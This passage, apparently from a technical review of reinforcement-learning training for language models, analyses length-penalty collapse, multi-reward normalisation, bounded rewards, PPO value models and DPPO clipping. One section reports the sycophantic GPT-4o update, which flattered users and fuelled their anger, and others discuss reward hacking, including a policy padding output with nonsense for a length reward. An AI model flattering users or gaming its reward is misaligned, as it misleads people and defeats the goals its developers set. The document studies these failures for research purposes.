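where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens. The length function is $f(\ell) = 1 - \ell/L$, with a maximum $L$ of 8,192 tokens, and $r_{\text{format}}$ adds 1 if the response has the required layout. So $\alpha$ sets the bonus for short correct answers and $\beta$ sets the length term on wrong ones. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

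Lee and colleagues call a run collapsed when the average reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark, and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. They held $\alpha$ at 0.3 and varied $\beta$. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens in the whole response. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens per response.

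| Step | $\beta=0$, run A | $\beta=0$, run B | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
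| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three settings with $\beta$ above zero collapsed. The two runs with $\beta = 0$ differed only in their random seed, and one of them also collapsed. Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length penalty on wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that rewarding brevity only in correct answers is safer but can still fail.

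The runs are weak evidence that the term on wrong answers caused the collapses. Run B and the run with $\beta = 0.01$ followed almost the same path, and three collapses out of three are not clearly different from one out of two. The formula as printed also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. With $\beta = 0.10$, the penalty is 0.088 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and only 0.039 for one of 5,000, whereas the paper's analysis assumes that the penalty grows with length. The formula may be a misprint, but if the code followed it, a larger $\beta$ should have delayed the collapse. That fits the onsets Lee and colleagues mark, at step 600 for 0.01, step 800 for 0.05 and step 1,000 for 0.10, though they attribute the timing to fluctuations early in training.

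Other rewards in the same study raise similar doubts. GRPO-LEAD, an earlier method, gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length, yet accuracy still fell to 55.8%. A reward that subtracted $0.3\,\ell/L$ from every response, right or wrong, ended at 68.0% accuracy with only 561 tokens per response, which does fit the paper's explanation. The rewards in all of these collapsed runs also favoured shorter correct answers, which may have been enough to cause the collapse. With no length term in the reward, accuracy was still 88.8% at step 1,000, and responses had become 26% shorter anyway.

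### How a small push towards brevity can win

Suppose the reward for a wrong answer of length $\ell$ is reduced by $0.01\,\ell/L$. Two wrong answers of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens then differ in reward by about 0.005. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.46 if 11 of 16 answers are correct. The advantages of the two wrong answers therefore differ by about 0.01, compared with about 2.2 between a correct and a wrong answer. This difference is tiny, but it favors shorter wrong answers in every update, and the accuracy reward does not counteract it until responses become too short to solve the problems.

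If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. With eight answers of 2,000 tokens and eight of 6,000, the shorter answers get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. The coefficient of 0.01 cancels out, so a penalty 30 times as large would give the same update. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets all 16 answers wrong in 2.8% of groups. As overly short reasoning lowers accuracy, these groups become more common, and each one pushes the model towards even shorter responses.

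The same thing can happen on easy problems when only correct answers earn a brevity bonus. A model that solves a problem 98% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 72% of groups, and the bonus then determines the whole update. This may be why run B collapsed even though it had no penalty on wrong answers. A normalised advantage in a group of 16 never exceeds about 3.9, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to argue that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become nearly equal. But the advantages don't shrink either, so a difference of ten tokens can count as much as one of 4,000.

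The remedy Lee and colleagues propose, ACOER, gives a wrong answer no length term and a correct answer the reward

$$1 + \alpha_t\, \frac{\log\big(1 + 5(1 - \ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

Here the budget $B_t$ is 85% of a moving average of correct answers' lengths, with a floor of 512 tokens, so the reward depends on an answer's length relative to the model's recent correct answers instead of a fixed maximum. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has dropped by 0.02 or more over a 100-step window. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The reported scores come from a single run, and a fixed correct-only bonus also remained stable in one of two runs, so it is too early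 to call ACOER stable. Lee and colleagues did not test larger models.

Length penalties can work. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted up to 0.5 from the reward, in proportion to length, when training Qwen 2.5 7B on a yes-or-no task about stories. This balanced accuracy and length surprisingly well, though the researchers expect the balance to be harder to strike in long-form writing. Rewarding longer output can also go wrong. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a reward for longer reasoning led the policy to write repetitive nonsense up to the context limit, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then gave the length reward only when the final answer was correct.

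### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI gives its fullest explanation of the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the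 new signal probably made the sycophancy worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Adding a new reward signal can weaken the influence of an existing one, even if the existing signal's weight stays the same. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.25, the frank answer gets the higher total, 0.725 to 0.625. With a weight of 0.75, the flattering answer gets the higher total, 1.075 to 0.975, so the policy learns to flatter even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

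OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the existing version seemed to like it. These tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so part of the evidence for release came from the same kind of feedback that had just become a training reward. A policy that had learned to win approval would get better ratings even if its answers had not improved.

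OpenAI describes the training only as reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used PPO. It did not disclose the primary reward signal, the weights of the signals, or the size of the model. It also published no run with one of the changes left out, and it calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The case is good evidence that a change to the mix of rewards can pass a large developer's tests, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The model remained capable and its early users liked it, so this was not a collapse.

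For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. OpenAI also trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from*.

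### Normalising each reward separately

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add them up and normalise the total. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that the rewards that vary most can then dominate the update, even if the others have substantial weights. Adding first also loses information. If one of two responses earns nothing and the other earns 1 point, the better response gets the same advantage as if it had earned 2.

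In *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward within the group, add the results, then normalise again across the whole batch. They trained three reasoning models on mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps and its longest responses grew sharply, whereas correctness kept improving with separate normalisation. The decline under GRPO is also evidence against a claim by Lee and colleagues that yes-or-no length penalties are immune to instability, although it was milder than the collapses in their experiments and length moved in the opposite direction.

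On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO and to 29.4% with separate normalisation. A 7B model fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with separate normalisation. A 4B model from another family fell from 63.7% to 54.6% and 56.9% respectively. Separate normalisation reduced the accuracy lost to the length limit in all three models but did not eliminate it, and the losses show no clear trend with model size.

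Liu and colleagues also tried reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5. The 7B model's responses exceeded the limit about as rarely as before, because staying short is much easier than solving the problem. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Combined with separate normalisation, this raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the original model's, though 12.3% of responses now exceeded the limit, compared with 0.2%.

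In a tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues found that a 1.5B model trained with GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation, never learned the required format. It scored 0%, against 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for separate normalisation. Separate normalisation could still be risky with a continuous length penalty. It would scale up small differences in length in every group, whereas a yes-or-no reward gives no signal once all responses are within the limit.

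### Soft penalties for overlong answers

A length penalty does less harm if it doesn't apply to responses that are already reasonably short. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained Qwen2.5-32B with no length penalty on responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that, the penalty grew steadily, reaching −1 at the hard limit of 20,480 tokens. It applied to wrong answers as well as correct ones, but it gave the policy no incentive to shorten responses already below the threshold.

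Adding this penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%. The team had already made two other changes, one of which excluded cut-off responses from training, so the gain might differ in another set-up. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from the soft penalty in a 3B model trained on an arithmetic game. The penalty produced the shortest responses of the methods compared, which limited exploration and performance. Its effect may depend heavily on the thresholds. *ReSPO* (2026) still used the penalty with a 30B model, starting at 4,096 tokens and reaching −1 at 8,192.

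### Bounded and centred rewards

In preference training, the rewards themselves can become too large. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the reference policy to the same prompt. Subtracting it *centres* the reward, and $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98, and one that scores 20 points higher gets almost exactly 1. So the policy has little to gain from chasing extreme scores.

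Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. After a correction for length, the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons with the raw reward and 70.8% with the bounded and centred reward. Rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum did nearly as well, at 67.0%. But clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0.0%, probably because the mean, and therefore the limit, rises with the policy's scores.

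The bounded reward did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It helped mainly by keeping the policy good for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop training.

On a second dataset, PPO with raw rewards failed earlier and more sharply in the larger of two Gemma2 models. Gemma2-2B began to over-optimise after about 10,000 steps and declined gradually, whereas Gemma2-9B began after 1,500 steps and its win rate fell to zero soon after step 2,600. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, but Qwen3-4B did not. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policy size, because Fu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each model and built its reward and value models from the same base model as the policy. PPO stayed stable on all four models with the bounded reward.

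Fu and colleagues think that bounding the reward helps mainly through its effect on the value model. Very large rewards make the value model's predictions harder to learn, and the resulting errors in the advantages cause updates that are too aggressive. The value model learns to predict the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards. Their theorem limits the variance of the return, but it adds little support because, with their discount factor of 0.999, the limit is one million. The training curves are better evidence, because the value model's loss was much steadier with bounded rewards. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which has no value model, but this may be partly because GRPO already rescales the rewards within each group.

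## PPO's value model: from InstructGPT to EasyPPO

Bounded rewards make the value model's task easier, but its predictions can still be wrong, and PPO uses them to compute every token's advantage. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and a single reward $R$ at the end, the advantage of token $t$ is $R - V(s_t)$. If the policy would complete a partial response correctly 30% of the time but the value model predicts 0.7, a correct completion gets an advantage of +0.3 instead of +0.7, and a wrong one gets −0.7 instead of −0.3.

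On average this error cancels out. As Lian notes, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the text so far leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But each update uses a limited number of responses, so a poor baseline makes it noisier. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the error no longer cancels, because the value model's later predictions stand in for part of the reward:

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t} R - V(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, V(s_{t+k})$$

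Here $T$ is the position of the last token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a standard setting, a token 100 positions before the end receives only 0.6% of the actual reward. The rest of its advantage comes from comparing the value model's predictions with one another.

### InstructGPT's small value model

Training a value model, like training the policy, requires storing a gradient for each parameter and, with the common AdamW optimiser, two running averages. A value model as large as the policy therefore roughly doubles the memory needed for training. It also has to process every response.

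OpenAI avoided most of this overhead by using a small value model for InstructGPT, a series of GPT-3 models that it trained with PPO to follow instructions. It initialised the value model from a reward model and, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used only reward models with 6 billion parameters, even for a policy with 175 billion. It did this to save compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model "could be unstable", which made it less suitable as a value model.

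The instability arose while OpenAI was training the reward model on human comparisons, before PPO began. It therefore suggests that a large value model may be hard to obtain, but not that PPO collapses more easily with a large policy. The small value model, with about 1/29 as many parameters as the largest policy, also worked well enough. People preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

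According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, later developers usually made the value model about as large as the policy. The team considers a reliable value model hard to get, and harder still for longer responses and more complex tasks. Zheng and colleagues left value models out of the team's later stability analysis for the same reason. But this is one team's experience, and other developers have made value models work in particular settings.

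### VAPO: long responses and a biased start

Initialising the value model from a reward model, as OpenAI did, caused trouble once responses grew long. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B to reason about mathematics. With ordinary PPO and $\lambda = 0.95$, the model scored only 5% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Its responses became far shorter, and it answered without reasoning first.

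A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. When it is used as a value model, its predictions rise as the text gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token, the advantage formula with $\lambda = 0.95$ gives every token far from the end an advantage of about +0.2, in both correct and wrong responses.

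Yue and colleagues made seven changes to PPO that together raised the score to 60%. The most important was to train the value model for 50 steps before the policy started to change. Without this *value pretraining*, the score reached only 11%. The second was to train the value model on the actual final reward ($\lambda = 1$) while using a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. Without it, the score was 33%. The third was to raise the policy's $\lambda$ for longer responses. Without it, the score was 45%. Removing any one of the other four changes, which concerned clipping, sampling and the policy's loss, lowered the score to between 46% and 55%.

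These figures are strong evidence that the value model caused most of the problems in this set-up. Three repeated runs of the full method also peaked at 60% to 61% without crashing. DAPO, which has no value model, had reached 50% with the same base model.

For longer responses, VAPO sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens. This gives 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In both cases the first token receives only about two billionths of the actual reward, because $\lambda^\ell$ is close to $e^{-20}$. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the value model, which may be why value pretraining matters so much.

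### Two learning rates

PPO has separate learning rates for the policy and the value model. Yue and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the value model. The value model's target shifts as the policy changes, so the value model has to learn faster when the policy changes faster.

Lian (December 2025) compared two learning rates and linked the larger fluctuations at the higher rate to oversized policy updates. The comparison doesn't isolate the value model's effect, so we can't tell from it whether poor value predictions added to the fluctuations.

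In the same study, PPO performed about as well as GRPO. The model scored 48.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before training on an arithmetic game. It scored 50.3% after training with PPO and 50.8% after training with GRPO. Using a value model was therefore not much of a disadvantage for a small model on a simple task.

### HL-Gauss: predicting a reward by classification

A value model usually learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and a target based on the reward. *Start Classifying* (2026) tests a different loss in its method, HL-Gauss PPO. For mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1, it divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins, and the value model predicts a probability for each bin. The training target is a narrow bell curve centred on the target value, so most of the weight falls on two or three neighbouring bins. The method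 uses the average of the predicted distribution as $V$ and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 15.9% with ordinary PPO to 18.7%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. Classification alone doesn't explain the gain, because putting the whole target into one bin gave the 7B model only 14.9%. Most of the gain also depended on choosing the bell curve's width well, since accuracy was 16.5% when the standard deviation was two bins instead of three quarters of a bin.

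To measure the accuracy of the predictions, the study also estimated the true chance of success for thousands of partial responses by generating 256 completions of each. The ordinary value model was too optimistic about responses that would probably fail. Where the true chance was above zero but below 50%, its Brier score (the squared error of predicted probabilities) was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for HL-Gauss.

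According to *Start Classifying*, this optimism makes PPO punish failure more than it rewards success. By step 300, wrong responses had an average advantage of −0.60 and correct ones +0.23, whereas with HL-Gauss the two averages were almost equal in size. Normalising the advantages across a batch does remove this asymmetry from the averages, contrary to the paper's claim. If correct and wrong responses contribute the same number of tokens, subtracting the batch's mean changes −0.60 and +0.23 to −0.41 and +0.41. Normalisation cannot remove errors that differ between prompts or between parts of a response, so the better Brier score explains the gain more convincingly than the asymmetry does.

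### EasyPPO: what happens to cut-off responses

During training, software cuts off any response that reaches a set maximum length. A cut-off response usually gets a low reward even if its reasoning was sound, which adds noise to training. A common remedy is to leave these responses out of the policy update. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that also leaving them out of the value model's training can make PPO optimize the wrong objective.

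Take a single prompt, and let $C$ be the event that a response finishes before the limit. If the value model trains only on finished responses, it learns their average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)}{P(C)}$$

The denominator $P(C)$ is the probability of finishing, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)$ over the same responses. Differentiating the fraction therefore gives

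$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y)}{P(C)}\,\big(R(y) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, C\big]$$

with $V = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$. The last expression is exactly the average policy update when both networks ignore cut-off responses. PPO then maximises the reward *given that the response finishes*, and nothing in the update encourages the policy to finish.

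For example, suppose a policy uses a short method and a long method equally often. The short method always finishes and scores 0.6. The long method finishes only 20% of the time, scoring 0.9 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, so its average score is 0.18. If neither network trains on cut-off responses, the value model predicts 0.65. The long method's finished responses get an advantage of +0.25 and the short method's get −0.05, which moves the policy towards the method with the lower average score.

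If the value model also trains on the cut-off responses, it predicts 0.39, and the advantages become +0.51 and +0.21. Of every 100 responses, 50 are finished short ones and only 10 are finished long ones, so the short method now gets the stronger push overall. In general, this kind of filtering adds a second term to the update:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C)$$

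This term raises the probability of finishing whenever finished responses score better than the overall average.

The derivation treats a whole response as one action, assumes an accurate value model and ignores clipping and the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the exact result need not hold token by token. But they saw the predicted pattern when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded cut-off responses from the training of both networks, the average reward of finished responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100% and the reward over all responses stayed low. Training would therefore have appeared to be going well to anyone who looked only at finished responses.

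Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's update worked best, though cut-offs still spiked and the reward dropped near step 160. On mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, filtering both networks again led to more cut-offs and lower scores, and filtering only the policy's update led to a later collapse.

The derivation also suggests a risk for GRPO. If software removes cut-off responses before computing the group's average reward, that average approximates $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$ and has the same effect as the filtered value model. Keeping these responses in the average but out of the update avoids the problem.

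### Prompts with noisy rewards dominate the value model's gradient

Training the value model on all responses leaves it with another problem. The same policy may earn nearly identical rewards on one prompt and widely varying rewards on another. For a prompt $s$, Zhou and colleagues write the value prediction as $V(s) = W^\top h(s)$, where $h(s)$ is the network's internal representation and $W$ is its final layer. The squared-error loss then gives that layer a gradient whose expected squared size is

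$$\|h(s)\|^2 \Big[\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the error that training can correct. The second is the variation in rewards, which remains even when the prediction is perfect. Suppose the value model's prediction is exactly right for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. The sum in the brackets is then 0.09. For another prompt, the prediction is wrong by 0.1 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.03, so the sum is about 0.011. The first prompt gives a squared gradient about eight times as large, although its prediction is already correct.

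The noise would average to zero over infinitely many responses, but it still matters in a batch of 512. Zhou and colleagues measured gradients at steps 30, 60 and 90 of a run on programming problems and found that prompts with more variable rewards tended to contribute larger gradients. The pattern became stronger at later steps, as expected from the formula when prediction error shrinks. The trend was less uniform on mathematics problems.

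EasyPPO makes three changes to PPO:

- The policy update leaves out cut-off responses, but the value model trains on all of them.
- The value model's loss for each prompt is divided by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, with a minimum divisor for prompts whose rewards barely vary.
- The value model makes four updates per batch instead of one, each on a quarter of the responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes which prompts get the most weight, but not the ideal prediction for any prompt. In the mathematics runs, the reward was −1 or +1 and the minimum divisor was 0.25. A problem that the policy always solved or always failed therefore got four times the weight of one it solved half the time, even though the policy had more to learn from the latter.

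The smaller updates limit a side effect of *gradient clipping*, which scales a gradient down if it exceeds a maximum size and is separate from PPO's clipping of the importance ratio. If one extreme response makes the gradient too large, scaling it down weakens the signal from every other response in that update. With four updates, this affects only a quarter of the batch. However, each update averages out less noise. In an experiment without noise weighting, switching from one value update to four turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse. With the weighting, training was stable with one update or four.

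### How EasyPPO compares with VAPO and HL-Gauss

Zhou and colleagues compared five versions of PPO on three tasks. FrontierCS is a benchmark of open-ended programming problems with continuous scores, AIME 2024 tests mathematics, and in Search-R1 the model answers questions using several searches. All runs used Qwen3.5-9B or its base version. The table gives each run's best validation score on a scale from 0 to 100.

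| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering only the policy's update | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its extra loss on correct answers | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's relative gains over PPO were 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%. The gain on AIME was only 1.46 points, or less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. Best scores don't show the main difference between the methods, which appeared later in training. On Search-R1, PPO, VAPO and the version that only filtered the policy's update all fell to nearly zero, while EasyPPO kept its gains. Every method except EasyPPO collapsed on at least one task.

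The curves show one run per method and task, so some of these collapses may have been bad luck. Zhou and colleagues repeated only the FrontierCS comparison between EasyPPO and policy-only filtering, with three runs each. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the policy-only runs did. If the method made no difference, two collapses among six runs would both fall in the policy-only group one time in five. Stronger evidence for EasyPPO comes from its stability on three quite different tasks and from the experiments that changed one component at a time.

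HL-Gauss and VAPO did much worse here than in their own papers, where both clearly beat PPO. HL-Gauss scored below ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks. These results suggest that a fix for the value model may not carry over to a new task without further tuning. They don't refute the earlier results, because the model, data and length limits all differed, and VAPO lacked one of its seven changes.

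In all these runs, the policy made only one update per batch, so stale responses cannot explain the collapses. The experiments also do not show an effect of size, since every policy came from the same 9B family. VAPO used a single 32B model, and the HL-Gauss study used only Qwen models, whose 4B and 7B sizes came from different generations. InstructGPT's 175B reward model is still the most direct evidence in these papers that a larger value model is harder to train.

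Accurate predictions are not a reliable sign of a healthy run either. Zhou and colleagues tracked *explained variance*, which is 1 when the value model predicts every reward perfectly and 0 when it does no better than a constant guess. In the FrontierCS run with HL-Gauss, explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

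## PPO's clipping rule and large vocabularies: the DPPO experiments

Many PPO runs, unlike EasyPPO's, make several policy updates per batch and rely on clipping to keep the policy from moving too far. Qi and colleagues argue that clipping does this badly in language models because it depends on the probability of one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. They propose *divergence proximal policy optimisation* (DPPO) as a replacement.

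### The trust region

PPO improves a policy $\pi$ using responses that an earlier policy $\mu$ generated. It estimates the change in average reward by adding up the changes in the probabilities of individual tokens:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[R(y) \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for the whole response and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The sum is an approximation, because the probability of a response changes by the product of the ratios. If two tokens each become 10% more likely, the response becomes 21% more likely, while the sum gives 20%. If 100 tokens do, the response becomes about 13,800 times as likely, but the sum gives only 11 times. The estimate is reliable only close to $\mu$, in the *trust region*.

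The distance that matters here is the *total variation* between the two policies' probabilities for the next token:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s_t) - \mu(a \mid s_t)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[|\rho - 1|\big]$$

It is the total probability that has moved from some tokens to others, and it lies between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues prove two lower limits on the true change in average reward, $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$:

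$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2$$

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L - 4\xi\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big]$$

In these formulas $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward, $T$ is the maximum response length and $D$ is the largest total variation at any token. If $L$ exceeds the penalty subtracted from it, the update is certain to improve the policy. The first penalty grows with the square of $T$, and the second grows only in proportion to $T$. The table shows both penalties for $\xi = 1$ and a total variation of 0.001 at every token, along with the largest value $L$ could take.

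| Response length | Largest possible $L$ | Penalty, largest divergence | Penalty, average divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 20 | 200 | 40 |

At 10,000 tokens the first limit is uninformative, because its penalty is 200 and rewards between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2. Qi and colleagues prefer the second limit because it is tighter for long responses. But its penalty is always at least twice the largest possible $L$, so it can limit the damage from an update but never prove an improvement. The first limit can prove an improvement only if $(T-1)D$ is below 1, which for 10,000 tokens means moving less than about 0.0001 of the probability at any token.

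*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives limits that grow more slowly with length, but they all depend on the largest divergence at any token in the response. The paper argues that PPO cannot control this maximum by clipping tokens independently, and proposes dropping whole responses that exceed the limit.

### Rare and common tokens

PPO tests whether $|\rho_t - 1|$ is within the clip range for the one token sampled from $\mu$, without computing the total variation. The expected value of $|\rho_t - 1|$ under $\mu$ is twice the total variation, but a single sample can be far from that average. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes clipping as a limit on a noisy single-sample estimate of the divergence.

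Qi and colleagues give an example with two tokens. A rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100. With a clip range of 0.2, PPO would have stopped raising it at 0.00012, although the full rise is less than 0.01. A common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. PPO allows this fall of 0.19, although it is about 19 times as large as the rare token's rise.

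Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less. The probability ratios of such rare tokens are the most sensitive to small numerical differences between the training and inference engines, so PPO may clip a rare token even when the policy has barely changed.

To test whether clipping rare tokens slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and removed the clip range for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned much faster with both the upper and lower limits removed, which worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but the reward later dropped as entropy collapsed.

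They also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter model, and cited the numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since" among them as evidence that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the lists also include "the", "of" and commas, and the paper does not compare how often each token was clipped with how often it appears in ordinary responses. The experiment with the clip range removed is much stronger evidence.

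### DPPO's mask

DPPO replaces the ratio test with a test of the divergence itself. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a chosen threshold. The first condition holds when the update would move the token's probability further from its value under $\mu$. As in PPO, updates that bring the probability back always go through.

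Computing $D_t$ exactly would require both policies' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every token, which takes too much memory. Qi and colleagues offer two approximations:

- The *binary* version compares only the sampled token with everything else. The total variation then becomes $|\pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)|$, which needs only the two probabilities that PPO already uses.
- The *top-k* version tracks the 20 most likely tokens under $\mu$ and the sampled token, and groups the rest together. In one preference-training run, the 20 most likely tokens covered 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps.

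Both approximations can underestimate the divergence. Suppose the sampled token's probability stays at 0.3 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The true total variation is 0.5, but the binary approximation gives zero. In training, however, the two approximations performed about equally well.

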